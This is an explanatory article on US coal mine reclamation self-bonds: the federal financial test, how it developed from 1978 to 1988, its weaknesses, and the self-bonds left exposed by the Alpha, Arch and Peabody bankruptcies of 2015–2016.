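# Coal mine self-bonding and the Alpha, Arch and Peabody bankruptcies of 2015–2016

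## Mine reclamation, reclamation bonds and the coal slump of 2015–2016

Self-bonding lets a coal company in the United States guarantee the cost of restoring mined land with only its own signed promise to pay. Since 1977 federal law has required coal companies to restore the land they mine and to post a bond in case they fail. The law lets each state accept a company's own promise as that bond if the company's finances look strong enough. Between August 2015 and April 2016, three of the country's largest coal producers, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy with roughly $2 billion of such promises outstanding. Governments now face a similar choice over whether to let wealthy AI developers cover catastrophic losses from their own funds or require them to buy cover from someone else.

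### What reclamation requires

To open a surface mine, the operator clears the trees and other vegetation, removes and stores the topsoil, then breaks up the rock above the coal with explosives or other means. This leaves heaps of loose rock and earth called spoil. Such a mine can cover many square miles, according to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. By 2016 regulators had issued permits to disturb about 2.3 million acres.

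Mining also harms streams and groundwater. Sediment runs into streams, and minerals and heavy metals newly exposed to air and water can produce acid drainage that pollutes long after mining stops. A pit can lower the water table. In early 2016, The Nation's *Big Coal Is Bankrupt. Who Will Pay to Clean Up Its Mess?* described how digging had cut into aquifers and let water seep away in the Powder River Basin of north-eastern Wyoming, a former grassland that now holds several of the country's largest coal mines.

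Reclamation is the work of undoing this, to the standard set by the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 (SMCRA). The operator must restore the land so that it can support the use it could support before mining, or a use that the regulator considers better. Unless the regulator grants a variance, the operator must also fill and grade the site to its approximate original contour, removing the spoil piles and the highwalls (cliffs of bare rock left by the cut) and making the surface drain with the surrounding land. The site must then be replanted, and states can set detailed rules for this. West Virginia requires at least 500 woody plants per acre on land returning to forest, from at least five species of tree. Water leaving the site must meet Clean Water Act standards, and the operator must prevent material damage to water outside the permit area.

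The operator then has to show that the plants have taken, over a waiting period that GAO gives as 5 years where more than 26 inches of rain fall annually and 10 years in drier places. The company is liable under the bond for the life of the mine plus this waiting period, so a regulator who accepts a bond when a large mine opens may depend on it for decades. Regulators release the bond in three phases: part after filling, grading and drainage, part once the topsoil is in place and plants are established, and the rest when the waiting period has ended and the site meets every remaining requirement.

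Mined land can be restored to pasture. NHPR's *When Coal Companies Fail, Who Pays For The Cleanup?*, a radio report of February 2016, describes ranchers near Gillette, Wyoming, grazing cattle on reclaimed land that blends into the prairie but looks slightly flatter and more manicured. The Nation reported that coal producers had reclaimed only about 10 percent of the land they had torn up in Wyoming, while western states told High Country News in January 2016 that companies were up to date with the work and had not yet defaulted. Both statements could be true, since a company can hardly restore a pit that it is still digging. But with so little land reclaimed, most of the cleanup still had to be paid for when the companies ran short of money.

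### Permits, primacy and the amount of the bond

A company must have a permit before it starts mining. To get one, it must submit a plan that sets out how far it will dig and how and when it will reclaim the land. Once the regulator has approved the application, the company files its bond, and the regulator then issues the permit.

In most places that regulator is a state agency. SMCRA created the Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE) inside the Interior Department, but let states write their own programmes, subject to federal approval, because Congress thought terrain and climate varied too much for one office to run everything. A state with an approved programme has primacy. In 2017, 24 states had primacy, 23 of them with active coal mining, while OSMRE regulated mines directly in Tennessee and Washington and on the lands of four Indian tribes. In states with primacy,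 OSMRE evaluates the programme every year, inspects a sample of mines and can begin to withdraw primacy if the state will not correct a fault. It cannot simply forbid self-bonds, because SMCRA leaves that decision to the states.

Under the U.S. Code's *Performance bonds* section, a bond must be large enough to complete the reclamation plan if the operator defaults and the regulator has to do the work. The amount therefore depends on what an outsider would charge, which may differ from the cost to a mining company that already has machines and crews on site. OSMRE's *Reclamation Performance Bonds* (2017), an official overview, explains the calculation. The company submits an estimate, and the regulator does its own analysis of what a third party would need, considering the site's topography, geology, water and potential for revegetation. The amount is generally based on the point when the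 mine will have the most disturbed land. A company can bond a large site in stages, provided it adds to the bond before disturbing more land.

Regulators adjust the required bond amount as estimated reclamation costs change. In 2017 Wyoming cut the requirement for one mine by almost $35 million because fuel had become cheaper and the mine could share equipment with a neighbour. OSMRE raised the requirement for a mine on Navajo land by $5.7 million, partly for inflation and partly because the first calculation had left out the cost of bringing in machinery, and the company paid the increase. After recalculating a Utah operator's costs in 2014, regulators asked it for about $195,000 more, but the operator had filed for bankruptcy in 2013 and did not pay.

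Even a bond that pays in full may not cover the cost of reclamation, because regulators do not always set the right amount. In 2010 OSMRE examined bonding practice in 23 states and in 10 of them could not tell whether the bond for at least one sampled permit was adequate. Kentucky's method omitted the cost of moving equipment to and from the site, and OSMRE had begun to revoke the bonding part of the state's primacy before Kentucky raised its minimum bonds. Regulators also may not approve a mine that they expect to pollute water for the long term, so the original bond includes no money for treating such pollution. If it appears late in the mine's life, the operator may no longer be able to pay for treatment. GAO counted more than 450 bonds that operators forfeited between July 2007 and June 2016. Excluding cases that involved bond pools, the money covered the required work in about 52 percent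 of them and fell short in about 22 percent; for the rest, regulators did not yet know.

### Surety bonds, collateral bonds, self-bonds and pools

With a surety bond, the mine operator buys a guarantee from a licensed surety company. If the operator abandons the mine, the surety must pay the bond amount to the regulator or, if the regulator agrees, do the reclamation itself. The operator pays a yearly premium, set as a percentage of the bond, and may have to agree to repay the surety for anything it pays out. Some sureties also demand collateral. Before issuing a bond, the surety looks at the operator's credit rating, experience and net worth. If the operator later goes bankrupt or stops paying premiums, the surety cannot cancel the bond for that reason.

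A collateral bond is backed by assets that the company pledges to the regulator. These may be cash, certificates of deposit, government bonds, highly rated securities, a first claim on real estate, or a letter of credit, which is a bank's irrevocable promise to pay on demand. The regulator counts most of these assets at market value, less a margin for the cost of selling them.

eCFR's *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations*, the current text of the federal rules, defines a self-bond as an agreement to pay a fixed sum, signed by the applicant alone or with a corporate guarantor, another company that promises to pay if the applicant does not. No surety or pledged assets back the agreement. The statute requires "a history of financial solvency and continuous operation", which the regulations define through numerical tests. The state may still refuse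 a self-bond from a company that passes these tests.

Some states also run a bond pool. The operator posts a bond at a flat rate per acre, which can be less than the full cost of reclamation, and also pays into a common fund, usually through a fee per ton of coal mined. The state draws on the fund when a member leaves a site unreclaimed. OSMRE told GAO that six states had alternative systems of this kind.

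A company that self-bonds pays no premium and keeps the use of its cash and credit lines. The Nation cited an unnamed report that valued this benefit to coal producers at 78 cents per ton. That figure is best read as an order of magnitude, but it is not trivial compared with the $11.81 a ton it cost to produce coal in 2013 at Alpha's Belle Ayr, the highest-cost mine in the Powder River Basin.

A company with a surety bond pays a fee or has collateral frozen until it finishes reclaiming the land, so it has a reason to finish. Self-bonded companies lack this incentive, as OSMRE points out in *Petition To Initiate Rulemaking* (2016), its September decision on a request to tighten the rules. Self-bonding may therefore encourage a company to delay reclamation and so increase the liability that the self-bond is supposed to cover.

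### Alpha, Arch, Peabody and the fall of coal

Alpha, based in Virginia, mined in Appalachia and at two surface mines in the Powder River Basin. Arch operated the basin's second-largest surface mine. Peabody, then the world's largest coal company, owned the largest, North Antelope Rochelle, and also had self-bonds for mines in Colorado, New Mexico, Illinois and Indiana.

All three had also invested heavily in metallurgical coal, which is used to make steel, before prices collapsed, and they ended up deep in debt, High Country News reported. Their Wyoming mines produced coal for power stations and had little to do with the price of steelmaking coal. But a self-bond is backed only by the company's own finances, so the debt from metallurgical coal also put the restoration of the Wyoming mines at risk.

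The market for power-station coal was shrinking at the same time. Power plants had historically used about 90 percent of American coal, but between 2013 and 2015 owners retired 24 gigawatts of coal-fired capacity, and they had announced more closures for every year through 2021. These figures come from OSMRE (2016), a policy advisory that the agency sent to the states that August. Utilities were switching from coal to cheap shale gas, and coal stockpiles had reached their highest level in 25 years. Demand from China was also falling, according to a Reuters report carried by the American Bankruptcy Institute. OSMRE did not expect supply and demand to balance again before 2021.

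OSMRE's May 2016 list of causes also included "unsuccessful business decisions", which differ from the industry-wide causes. Debt is specific to a company, and a regulator could in principle have spotted it in the accounts, but the loss of customers hit every coal producer at once, including any that might otherwise have been a state's safe self-bonders.

Alpha filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in August 2015, Arch in mid-January 2016 and Peabody in April. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it restructures its debts. By early 2016 Peabody's shares had lost more than 99 percent of their 2008 peak value.

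### How much was self-bonded

OSMRE's *Petition To Initiate Rulemaking* (2016), the notice of 20 May that opened the request for tighter rules to public comment, gives the most complete national count of self-bonds. Using the latest data from the states, the agency put outstanding self-bonds at about $3.86 billion, of which over $2.4 billion came from companies that had filed for bankruptcy. Eighteen states allowed self-bonding, and eleven had self-bonded sites. Environmental groups often repeated both dollar figures, and the Sierra Club, which used them in July 2016, took them from this notice.

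Wyoming held by far the largest share of self-bonds, $2.25 billion in January 2016. Self-bonds covered three-quarters of the state's cleanup costs, and more than half in each of Colorado, North Dakota, Indiana and Texas, according to NHPR.

In its August advisory, OSMRE gave a lower figure for the bankrupt companies, about $2 billion, which three of the largest operators "had held". The agency did not reconcile this with the $2.4 billion it gave in May, so any explanation is inference. The May figure covers "several" companies and may include smaller bankrupt firms. The dates of the data also matter, because self-bonds were disappearing during these months. *Feds Put Self-Bonding Up For Public Comment* (Paterson, 2016) reports that Peabody replaced its Colorado self-bonds just before it filed for bankruptcy. State data with a lag would still have included them. The gap also matches the $411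 million that Alpha had self-bonded in Wyoming and would have to replace on leaving bankruptcy, but this probably does not explain it, because the August figure describes what the companies had held in the past and so should include Alpha's bonds.

Separate reports put the three companies' combined self-bonds anywhere from about $2.1 billion to $2.6 billion. Alpha had at least $650 million in Wyoming and West Virginia together, and Arch had nearly $500 million in Wyoming. For Peabody, Paterson reported over $1 billion of self-bonds at filing, while The Nation reported $1.4 billion of reclamation obligations a little earlier. The American Geosciences Institute (2016) attributed roughly two-thirds of $3.8 billion to the three companies, which is near the top of the range.

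The national total of self-bonds also changed, and by July it stood at $3.6 billion across about ten states, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulator Vows Changes to Mine Cleanup Program* (2016). That August, NRDC's statement *Federal Government Urges State to end “Self-Bonding” for Coal Companies* attributed the same sum to the three bankruptcies alone, which overstates their share by more than $1 billion on any of OSMRE's counts.

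By any of these figures, the self-bonds were large relative to the value of the companies that had issued them. The Sierra Club compared the $3.86 billion with an estimated $4.5 billion stock market value for all American coal producers in mid-2016.

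## The financial test for self-bonding

Section 509 of SMCRA normally requires a surety bond, or a deposit of cash or securities, to guarantee reclamation. Subsection (c) allows a self-bond instead if the applicant shows, to the regulator's satisfaction, that it has an agent who can receive legal papers and a history of solvency and continuous operation "sufficient for authorization to self-insure or bond such amount".

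Congress did not specify how many years of operation were enough, how to measure solvency or how large a self-bond a company of a given size could have. It also told regulators to look at a company's history, although the reclamation might not be due for decades. OSMRE had to turn this provision into a test, and took from 1978 to 1983 to settle on one.

### From secured to unsecured promises

In September 1978, OSMRE proposed capping a company's bond obligations on all its coal permits at half its net worth. In the final rule of March 1979, it lowered the cap on self-bonds to one-sixth of net worth, to bring it closer to the ratio that surety companies used. It also required the company to give the regulator a mortgage or other security interest in property worth at least as much as the bond, so the regulator would have a claim on that property if the company failed.

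A petition in May 1979 objected that a self-bond secured with collateral was simply a collateral bond, which the law already allowed. OSMRE granted the petition, and in January 1980 it proposed to drop both the mortgage and the cap, leaving ten years of continuous operation as the only test of eligibility. But in August 1980 OSMRE kept the 1979 rule.

Several industry groups, including the National Coal Association and the Pennsylvania Coal Mining Association, then sued, arguing that the rules unduly favoured large operators. While the suits were pending, OSMRE proposed to leave the details to the states. Some commenters wanted more federal guidance, and surety companies warned that loosely run self-bonding might drive them out of the coal business. OSMRE settled the suits in December 1981 and suspended the 1979 rule, except for passages that repeated the statute. It proposed a replacement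 in August 1982 and issued the final version a year later.

| Version | Minimum record | Cap on self-bonds | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 proposal | 10 years of compliance | One-half of net worth | None |
| 1979 rule, kept in 1980 | 10 years of operation | One-sixth of net worth | Property worth at least the bond |
| January 1980 proposal | 10 years of operation | None | None |
| 1981 proposal | Left to states | Left to states | Left to states |
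| 1983 rule | 5 years of operation | One-quarter of tangible net worth | None |

The 1983 rule therefore both raised the cap and removed the collateral requirement. States could still demand collateral. Where they did not, their protection depended on choosing companies that would not fail and on limiting how much each could self-bond.

### What a company must show

The 1983 rule, 30 CFR 800.23, first requires a company to have operated continuously for the five years before it applies. The regulator may disregard an interruption that was beyond the company's control and does not affect its chances of staying in business. The company must then meet one of these financial criteria:

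- its most recent bond issue has a current rating of "A" or higher from Moody's or Standard & Poor's, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts;
- it has a tangible net worth of at least $10 million; or
- it has at least $20 million of fixed assets in the United States, meaning plants and equipment but not land or unmined coal.

A company that qualifies on its net worth or fixed assets must also meet two ratio requirements. Its total liabilities can be at most 2.5 times its net worth, and its current assets (cash and whatever it expects to turn into cash within about a year) must be at least 1.2 times its current liabilities (debts due over the same period). A company that qualifies on an "A" rating doesn't have to meet either requirement.

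A company's self-bonds for coal mining, added up across all states, may not exceed 25 percent of its tangible net worth in the United States. This cap applies to every self-bonded company, including those with an "A" rating. To apply it, a state has to know how much the company has self-bonded in other states.

The company must submit accounts for its latest financial year with its application. An independent accountant must have audited or reviewed them, and the regulator must reject the application if the accountant gives an adverse opinion. The company must also submit unaudited accounts for any later quarters.

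Finally, two corporate officers sign an indemnity agreement that commits the company to finish the reclamation plan or pay the regulator what that would cost, up to the bond amount. If several parties sign, the regulator can pursue any one of them for the whole sum. Where state law permits, the agreement takes effect as a court judgment once the regulator declares the bond forfeit, so the regulator can collect sooner.

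The eCFR text of July 2026 still has the same thresholds, ratios and cap as the rule of August 1983. OSMRE's *Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations; Permanent Regulatory Program; Performance Bonds* (1988) made the main addition, which allowed companies other than a parent to guarantee a self-bond. OSMRE amended this part of the regulations again in December 2016 but, according to an editorial note in the 2018 eCFR edition, removed those amendments in November 2017, as the Congressional Review Act required.

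The industry once sought a higher cap. In July 1986 OSMRE (1986) published a petition to let a company exceed 25 percent if it could assure its continued operation, judged partly by its marketing history and the value of its coal reserves. The cap has remained at 25 percent.

States that allow self-bonding must have rules at least as effective as the federal test. The Illinois General Assembly's *Title 62* repeats the federal cap almost word for word. Wyoming wrote its own provisions on ratios and on the share of tangible net worth that a company could self-bond, and submitted changes to them for federal review, according to OSMRE's *Wyoming Regulatory Program*. OSMRE's *Proposed Rulemaking for Self-Bonding and Financial Assurance* reports that a few states ruled out self-bonds.

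### Where the numbers came from

OSMRE took much of the test from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had issued similar rules for hazardous waste sites in April 1982. EPA had compared the accounts of bankrupt and surviving firms to find the ratios that best predicted bankruptcy, and it required owners of waste sites to meet two of three ratios. OSMRE chose two of the three and required both.

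It also set the limits slightly looser than EPA's, for two reasons. Coal companies would have no choice of ratios, and figures from Dun & Bradstreet, a business information company, showed that looser limits were closer to the norm for coal companies of the relevant size. The second reason is questionable because comparing a company with industry norms can reveal that it is weaker than its peers, but not whether the peers are safe.

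OSMRE based the $10 million threshold on failure rates. In its August 1982 proposal for the rule now in the eCFR, it cited EPA's finding that 22 in every 10,000 firms with a tangible net worth above $10 million failed, almost half the rate for smaller firms. OSMRE did not say what period this covered. If the rate is annual and stays constant, about 6 percent of such firms would fail over 30 years, a realistic lifetime for a bond on a large mine. That is a fairly small risk for a single company, but the average covers firms of all kinds and does not show how many coal companies might fail together in a slump. By October 2016, dozens of coal companies were reorganising or liquidating under court supervision, some for the second time in a few years, according to Risk & Insurance's *Self-Bonding Shortcomings* (2016).

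For the rating criterion, EPA accepted any of the top four ratings but also required $10 million in tangible net worth. OSMRE dropped the net worth requirement. It accepted only the top three ratings so that a company relying on its rating alone would be more likely to survive a depressed economy.

The fixed-asset criterion has the weakest justification. OSMRE conceded in the 1982 proposal that an operator might have "little equity" in its plant and equipment, but reasoned that owning $20 million of such assets at least showed that lenders had confidence in the business. However, borrowing also creates creditors who may take the equipment if the company fails, as one commenter pointed out. The ratios OSMRE added to the final rule partly address this objection, because a company that had borrowed nearly the whole value of its assets would exceed the limit on liabilities.

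Dun & Bradstreet's data suggested that 130 coal companies could meet the proposed criteria, and that halving both dollar thresholds would allow another 70 to qualify. One state regulator wanted lower thresholds, arguing that the cap provided the real protection. OSMRE refused because nobody had shown that lower thresholds would be safe enough.

Commenters disagreed most widely about the cap. Two preferred 50 percent of net worth, another suggested 100 percent, and one wanted no cap because the other tests already established that the company was sound. Another asked OSMRE to keep the old limit of one-sixth. OSMRE called one-sixth "overly restrictive" given the other financial tests and described 25 percent as a cushion from which the regulator could try to recover its money if a company failed. It did not calculate how much creditors usually recover from a failed company, a figure needed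 to size such a cushion.

Interior's current rules on offshore oil spills are stricter than its rules for coal self-bonding. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *What financial test procedures must I use*, a company that relies on its net worth can self-insure for no more than a tenth of its shareholders' equity. A second calculation, based on its plant and equipment, can lower the limit further. The comparison is imperfect because a spill may never happen, while every mine needs reclamation, but that difference seems to justify a tighter limit for coal.

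### The "foolhardy" comment and OSMRE's reply

The preamble to OSMRE's 1983 rule, whose text eCFR still publishes, records a long exchange with a commenter who called the proposed criteria "foolhardy" because they did not ensure that the company would have any free assets when the regulator needed them. A high rating or a large net worth at the time of application did not give the regulator timely access to money.

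The commenter cited the Blue Coal Company, which had gone bankrupt even though the commenter thought it would probably have passed the proposed test. The commenter warned that the regulator would be an unsecured creditor with no priority in such a bankruptcy, and that one large failure could do more environmental damage than many small ones. The commenter wanted a self-bonding company to pledge property to the regulator or set aside liquid assets that no other creditor could claim.

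OSMRE replied that a pledge of property would turn the self-bond into a collateral bond, and that Congress had intended to allow an unsecured option. It argued that this option was acceptable because companies that passed the test were unlikely to go bankrupt, and any that did would have enough assets left to pay for reclamation. It did not address the point about the damage from a single large failure.

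The second of these grounds is hard to reconcile with what OSMRE wrote elsewhere in the preamble. When a commenter asked what would happen in a bankruptcy, OSMRE answered that the regulator would "probably be in the position of unsecured creditor". It said that proceedings would often be long, and that the regulator might have to settle for less than the full amount and then find money elsewhere to finish the work. In reply to another commenter, it acknowledged that this burden could ultimately fall on taxpayers. The case for the rule therefore depended mainly on bankruptcy being improbable.

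OSMRE argued that self-bonding might be worth the risk because it saved operators money and the chance of default was small. But the state would bear the loss if an operator defaulted, and it charged no premium for taking on that risk. Even if the risk was as small as OSMRE believed, taxpayers were worse off unless they gained in some other way from cheaper coal mining.

OSMRE also wanted the test to be simple enough for states to decide who could self-bond without employing experts in financial analysis. It therefore rejected a model from Pennsylvania, where a company had to provide three years of audited accounts, show that it had not defaulted on any significant obligation for three years, and demonstrate that forfeiting its bonds would not materially affect its ability to stay in business. The last condition comes close to the question a regulator most needs to answer, but someone has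 to judge whether the evidence satisfies it.

States could also have paid outsiders for that judgement. The Interior Department's royalty office now does something similar when a company appeals against an order to pay. The office presumes that the company is solvent if its net worth, less the security the office would otherwise require for the appealed orders, exceeds $300 million. Below that level, the company can pay a $50 fee and ask the office to consult a credit-reporting service, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. A credit report can reflect events that a company's last annual accounts do not, though it may not be enough to assess a promise that lasts for decades.

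OSMRE dropped another forward-looking check after accountants objected to it. The proposed rule would have required an independent accountant's opinion on whether the company could meet all its obligations under the reclamation plan. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants objected that an audit establishes whether accounts give a fair picture at the time and does not predict future events. OSMRE accepted this and asked only for an opinion on the accounts. The accountants were right about audits, but OSMRE did not find anyone else to judge whether the company could meet its reclamation obligations.

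OSMRE rejected a request to make acceptance automatic for companies that passed the test, because a company's past conduct might justify refusal even when its finances were good. Another commenter doubted that regulators had this discretion in states whose laws forbid rules stricter than the federal ones. OSMRE insisted that they could still refuse a self-bond.

Sureties worried instead that if the strongest companies stopped buying surety bonds, only weaker customers would remain. Sureties might then stop bonding coal mines. OSMRE accepted that some of the larger companies would leave the surety market but thought its other changes would help. One change let an operator cover the earthmoving with a surety bond and the long wait for plants to become established with another kind of bond. A surety industry commenter on OSMRE's companion rule of July 1983 welcomed the changes but expected them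 to do little for small and medium-sized operators.

### A worked example

A hypothetical coal company without an "A" rating has assets of $6.0 billion, of which $0.4 billion is intangible, and liabilities of $4.0 billion. Its current assets are 1.5 times its current liabilities, so it passes that ratio. The price of coal then falls, and the company takes a $700 million write-down, reducing the recorded value of its mines to what it now accepts they are worth.

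| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $6.0 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Total liabilities | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Net worth | $2.0 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Liabilities divided by net worth (limit 2.5) | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Tangible net worth | $1.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Cap on self-bonds (25 percent) | $400 million | $225 million |

Before the write-down, the company passes comfortably and can self-bond up to $400 million. Afterwards, it exceeds the limit on the ratio of liabilities to net worth, and its cap is 44 percent lower, although its assets have shrunk by less than 12 percent. The cap falls by a larger percentage because the company still owes $4.0 billion, so the whole loss comes out of its net worth.

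If a company's liabilities are *r* times its net worth, its total assets are (1 + *r*) times its net worth, so a given percentage fall in assets reduces net worth by (1 + *r*) times that percentage. At the starting ratio of 2.0, the multiple is 3. At the legal limit of 2.5, it is 3.5, so a fall of about 29 percent in assets would eliminate the company's net worth. The company in the example would breach the limit if it wrote down its assets by more than $400 million, which is less than 7 percent of their value.

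The two parts of the test also measure net worth differently. OSMRE left goodwill and other intangibles out of the cap because they are hard to value and sell, but counted them in the ratio because analysts customarily do. If it had used tangible net worth for both, the company would have started exactly at the limit of 2.5, with no room for a write-down.

Suppose the company had used its full allowance of $400 million. Because it no longer meets any of the financial criteria, it must replace all $400 million within 90 days, not just the $175 million above the new cap. It must therefore ask banks or sureties for this cover just after publishing accounts that show a large loss. The write-down does not reduce its cash, however, so its ratio of current assets to current liabilities still looks healthy.

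Under the 1979 rule, the same company could have self-bonded up to $333 million, one-sixth of its original net worth. The lower cap makes only a modest difference here, and the collateral requirement matters much more because it would have given the regulator a mortgage or similar claim on property worth at least the amount of the bond.

### Weaknesses of the test

Apart from the credit rating, the figures in the test all come from past accounts. After accepting a self-bond, the regulator may, but need not, ask for new figures within 90 days of the end of each financial year. Even if it asks every year, it can be relying on accounts that describe the company as it was nearly 15 months earlier. Between updates, the regulator depends on the company to report immediately, as the rule requires, if it stops meeting the criteria.

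The test also uses the book value of mines and equipment, which may stay high for some time after investors have concluded that the assets are worth much less. A 25 percent cap applied to the Sierra Club's $4.5 billion estimate of the industry's stock market value would have allowed about $1.1 billion of self-bonds, less than a third of what OSMRE counted in May 2016. This is only a rough comparison, because several producers were already bankrupt and the rule has never used market value. A test based on share prices would sometimes raise false alarms because prices are volatile, but it would have given regulators much earlier warning than annual accounts.

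Inflation has eroded the dollar thresholds. Consumer prices rose roughly 2.4 times between 1983 and 2015, so thresholds with the same real value would have been about $24 million of tangible net worth or $48 million of fixed assets. This probably matters less than it appears, because the cap shrinks with the company. A company with just $10 million of tangible net worth can self-bond no more than $2.5 million. The largest producers would have easily met an updated threshold, so in practice their self-bonding depended on the ratios, the rating and the cap.

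A more serious flaw is that the company may already have pledged its assets to lenders. The commenter who called the criteria foolhardy had also asked OSMRE to make companies disclose their other financial obligations in full. OSMRE agreed that disclosure would be helpful but did not require it, reasoning that these obligations would already reduce the company's net worth. Net worth does reflect the total of these obligations, but it does not show which creditors will be paid first.

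The company in the example had a tangible net worth of four times its self-bonds when it applied, but its bankruptcy could still leave the regulator short. Suppose it cannot replace its self-bonds and goes bankrupt, and a sale of its assets raises $3.6 billion. Of its $4.0 billion in liabilities, $3.0 billion is debt secured on all those assets, and the rest is unsecured, including the $400 million of reclamation. The secured lenders take their $3.0 billion, which leaves $600 million for $1.0 billion of unsecured claims. If the regulator ranks equally with the other unsecured creditors, as OSMRE expected, it receives $240 million and is $160 million short. If the sale raises $3.0 billion or less, the regulator receives nothing.

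The cap cannot prevent this, because net worth is what remains after a company has paid everyone it owes. Losses use it up first, and an insolvent company has none left. Net worth therefore indicates how far a company is from failure, but after a failure the regulator can draw only on assets that the company has kept free of other claims. OSMRE eventually moved towards this view. In August 2016, its aims for a new rule included backing a set percentage of all self-bonds with collateral that no other creditor had a claim on, according to World Coal's *OSMRE to begin rulemaking on self-bonding for coal mines*.

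The value of a coal company's assets also depends on the price of coal. OSMRE recognised this in 1983 when it excluded unmined coal from the $20 million fixed-asset criterion, explaining that the coal's value depended on mining and market conditions and that it was hard to sell. But OSMRE did not exclude coal from net worth. Tangible net worth leaves out items such as goodwill and patents, but it can still include coal reserves that a company records as assets. Those reserves can therefore help a company meet the limit on its ratio of liabilities to net worth, and can raise its self-bonding cap. Mining equipment also loses value when many mines are closing and few companies are buying.

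When coal loses value, a self-bonded company becomes more likely to abandon its mines just as the assets behind its promise shrink. Other coal companies are in the same position. OSMRE designed the test to assess companies one at a time, and the cap limits what each of them can promise. No federal limit applies to the share of a state's total reclamation cost that can depend on self-bonds from a single industry, so Wyoming could have three-quarters of its cleanup costs covered by them.

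## Guarantees from subsidiaries of indebted parent companies

The financial test applies to the company that backs a self-bond, which may not be the company that owes most of the group's debts. Peabody and Arch were both deep in debt, and by the end of 2014 neither parent could have met the required ratios on its own accounts. Both groups continued to self-bond because subsidiaries with stronger balance sheets guaranteed the bonds.

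### How the rules came to allow it

The company that holds a mining permit may be a small part of a large group. OSMRE's 1983 rule therefore let a parent guarantee its subsidiary's self-bond, and only one of the two had to pass the test. The agency defined a parent as a corporation that owns or controls the applicant. It reasoned that a company was unlikely to give a guarantee unless it could control the applicant's actions, and that the guarantee would give the parent a direct interest in the applicant's success.

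But this definition did not require the parent to be at the top of the group. The parent could be a holding company owned by a heavily indebted company, whose finances the rule did not test.

In September 1985, two industry associations asked OSMRE to accept guarantees from companies that were not parents, because some coal companies could not afford their bonds. OSMRE had rejected this idea in 1983 because an outside company might have no direct interest in reclamation. In its 1986 decision, OSMRE explained that it had changed its position because of the San Juan mine in New Mexico. Utah International operated the mine, which was the only coal supplier to a power plant owned by the Public Service Company of New Mexico. The utility did not own the mine operator, but it had a strong economic interest in a well-run mine. However, that interest is strongest while the mine is producing coal,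 and much of the reclamation comes later.

In the same decision, OSMRE refused to let companies replace part of a bond with a reclamation fund they controlled. One reason was that the regulator would have no priority claim on the fund if the company became insolvent. OSMRE allowed corporate guarantees, although they have the same weakness.

The final rule of January 1988 lets a regulator accept a guarantee from any corporation, under these conditions:

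- The guarantor must pass the whole financial test and have operated continuously for five years, though not necessarily in coal mining.
- The mine operator must also have operated for five years and must submit its accounts, but it does not have to meet the financial criteria.
- The guarantor's own self-bonds and all the self-bonds it guarantees may not exceed 25 percent of its tangible net worth in the United States.
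- Both companies must sign the indemnity agreement, with an affidavit that it is legally valid.

An environmental group objected that outside guarantors would have no stake in the mine. OSMRE replied that signing the agreement would give them a stake, and that a guarantor's financial strength mattered more. At least nine sureties and two banks had recently failed, affecting more than 400 mining companies and leaving regulators without the money for reclamation. OSMRE concluded that a sound corporation might be as safe as some sureties.

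This is a reasonable argument for accepting a utility as guarantor. It is much weaker for a company in the same group as the mine operator, because both are likely to get into financial trouble at the same time. Yet the rule covers "any corporate guarantor" and makes no exception for such companies.

OSMRE also argued that nobody had abused self-bonding in the previous five years. But elsewhere in the preamble it reported a lack of applications for self-bonds at the federal level, so there had been little opportunity for abuse. It wanted regulators to monitor guarantors through state insurance commissions or the Treasury's list of approved sureties, although neither was designed to track a coal company's holding subsidiary.

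### Wyoming's provisions

Wyoming's rules applied the 25 percent cap separately to mine operators and parent guarantors, and OSMRE considered these terms equivalent to its own. In 2006 the state proposed raising the cap to 35 percent for operators and 30 percent for parent guarantors if their liabilities were at most 1.5 times their net worth and their current assets at least 1.7 times current liabilities. It also proposed accepting guarantees from foreign companies, whether or not they were parents, and counting assets outside the United States.

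OSMRE questioned the foreign provisions and twice asked Wyoming to clarify its case for the higher caps. In October 2009 the agency approved some of the state's package, rejected some and deferred the rest.

Wyoming based its case on studies by Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which it said showed that lowering the ratio of liabilities to net worth from 2.5 to 1.5 was equivalent to moving from below investment grade to investment grade, and cut the probability of default by more than half. If so, a company that only just met the federal limit was a speculative borrower, and the test set a much lower standard for companies that qualified on their ratios than for those that qualified on an "A" rating.

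### Peabody Investments and Arch Western

In June 2015, Reuters compared the parent companies' securities filings with the federal ratios and found that, at the end of 2014, Peabody had failed both and Arch had failed the one for liabilities (reprinted in Insurance Journal as *U.S. Regulators Scrutinizing Coal Mines’ Clean-Up Insurance Program*, 2015). Peabody had lost $787 million that year, and its debt was rated "junk". It reported liabilities of about $10.5 billion and a net worth of $2.7 billion, a ratio of 3.8, above the limit of 2.5. A year later the ratio had reached 11.6, according to a complaint by the Environmental Law & Policy Center, an advocacy group, reported by Canary Media.

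In many states Peabody relied on the accounts of a subsidiary, Peabody Investments Corporation, instead of its own. Arch used Arch Western Resources in the same way. In May 2016 OSMRE noted that much of the $3.86 billion in outstanding self-bonds nationwide involved guarantors that were not parent companies.

Alpha shows what could happen to a company without a subsidiary's guarantee. Reuters named only Peabody and Arch as leading coal companies that used affiliates to self-bond. Wyoming withdrew Alpha's right to self-bond in the spring of 2015 after finding its finances too weak. Peabody kept its right in the state even though the parent company had failed both ratios.

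Peabody had self-bonded about $1.38 billion by March 2015. If Peabody Investments guaranteed all of it, the 25 percent cap required the subsidiary to have a tangible net worth of at least $5.5 billion, about twice the net worth of the whole group. A subsidiary can have a higher net worth than its group if the parent owes most of the debt, because the group's accounts include that debt and the subsidiary's do not.

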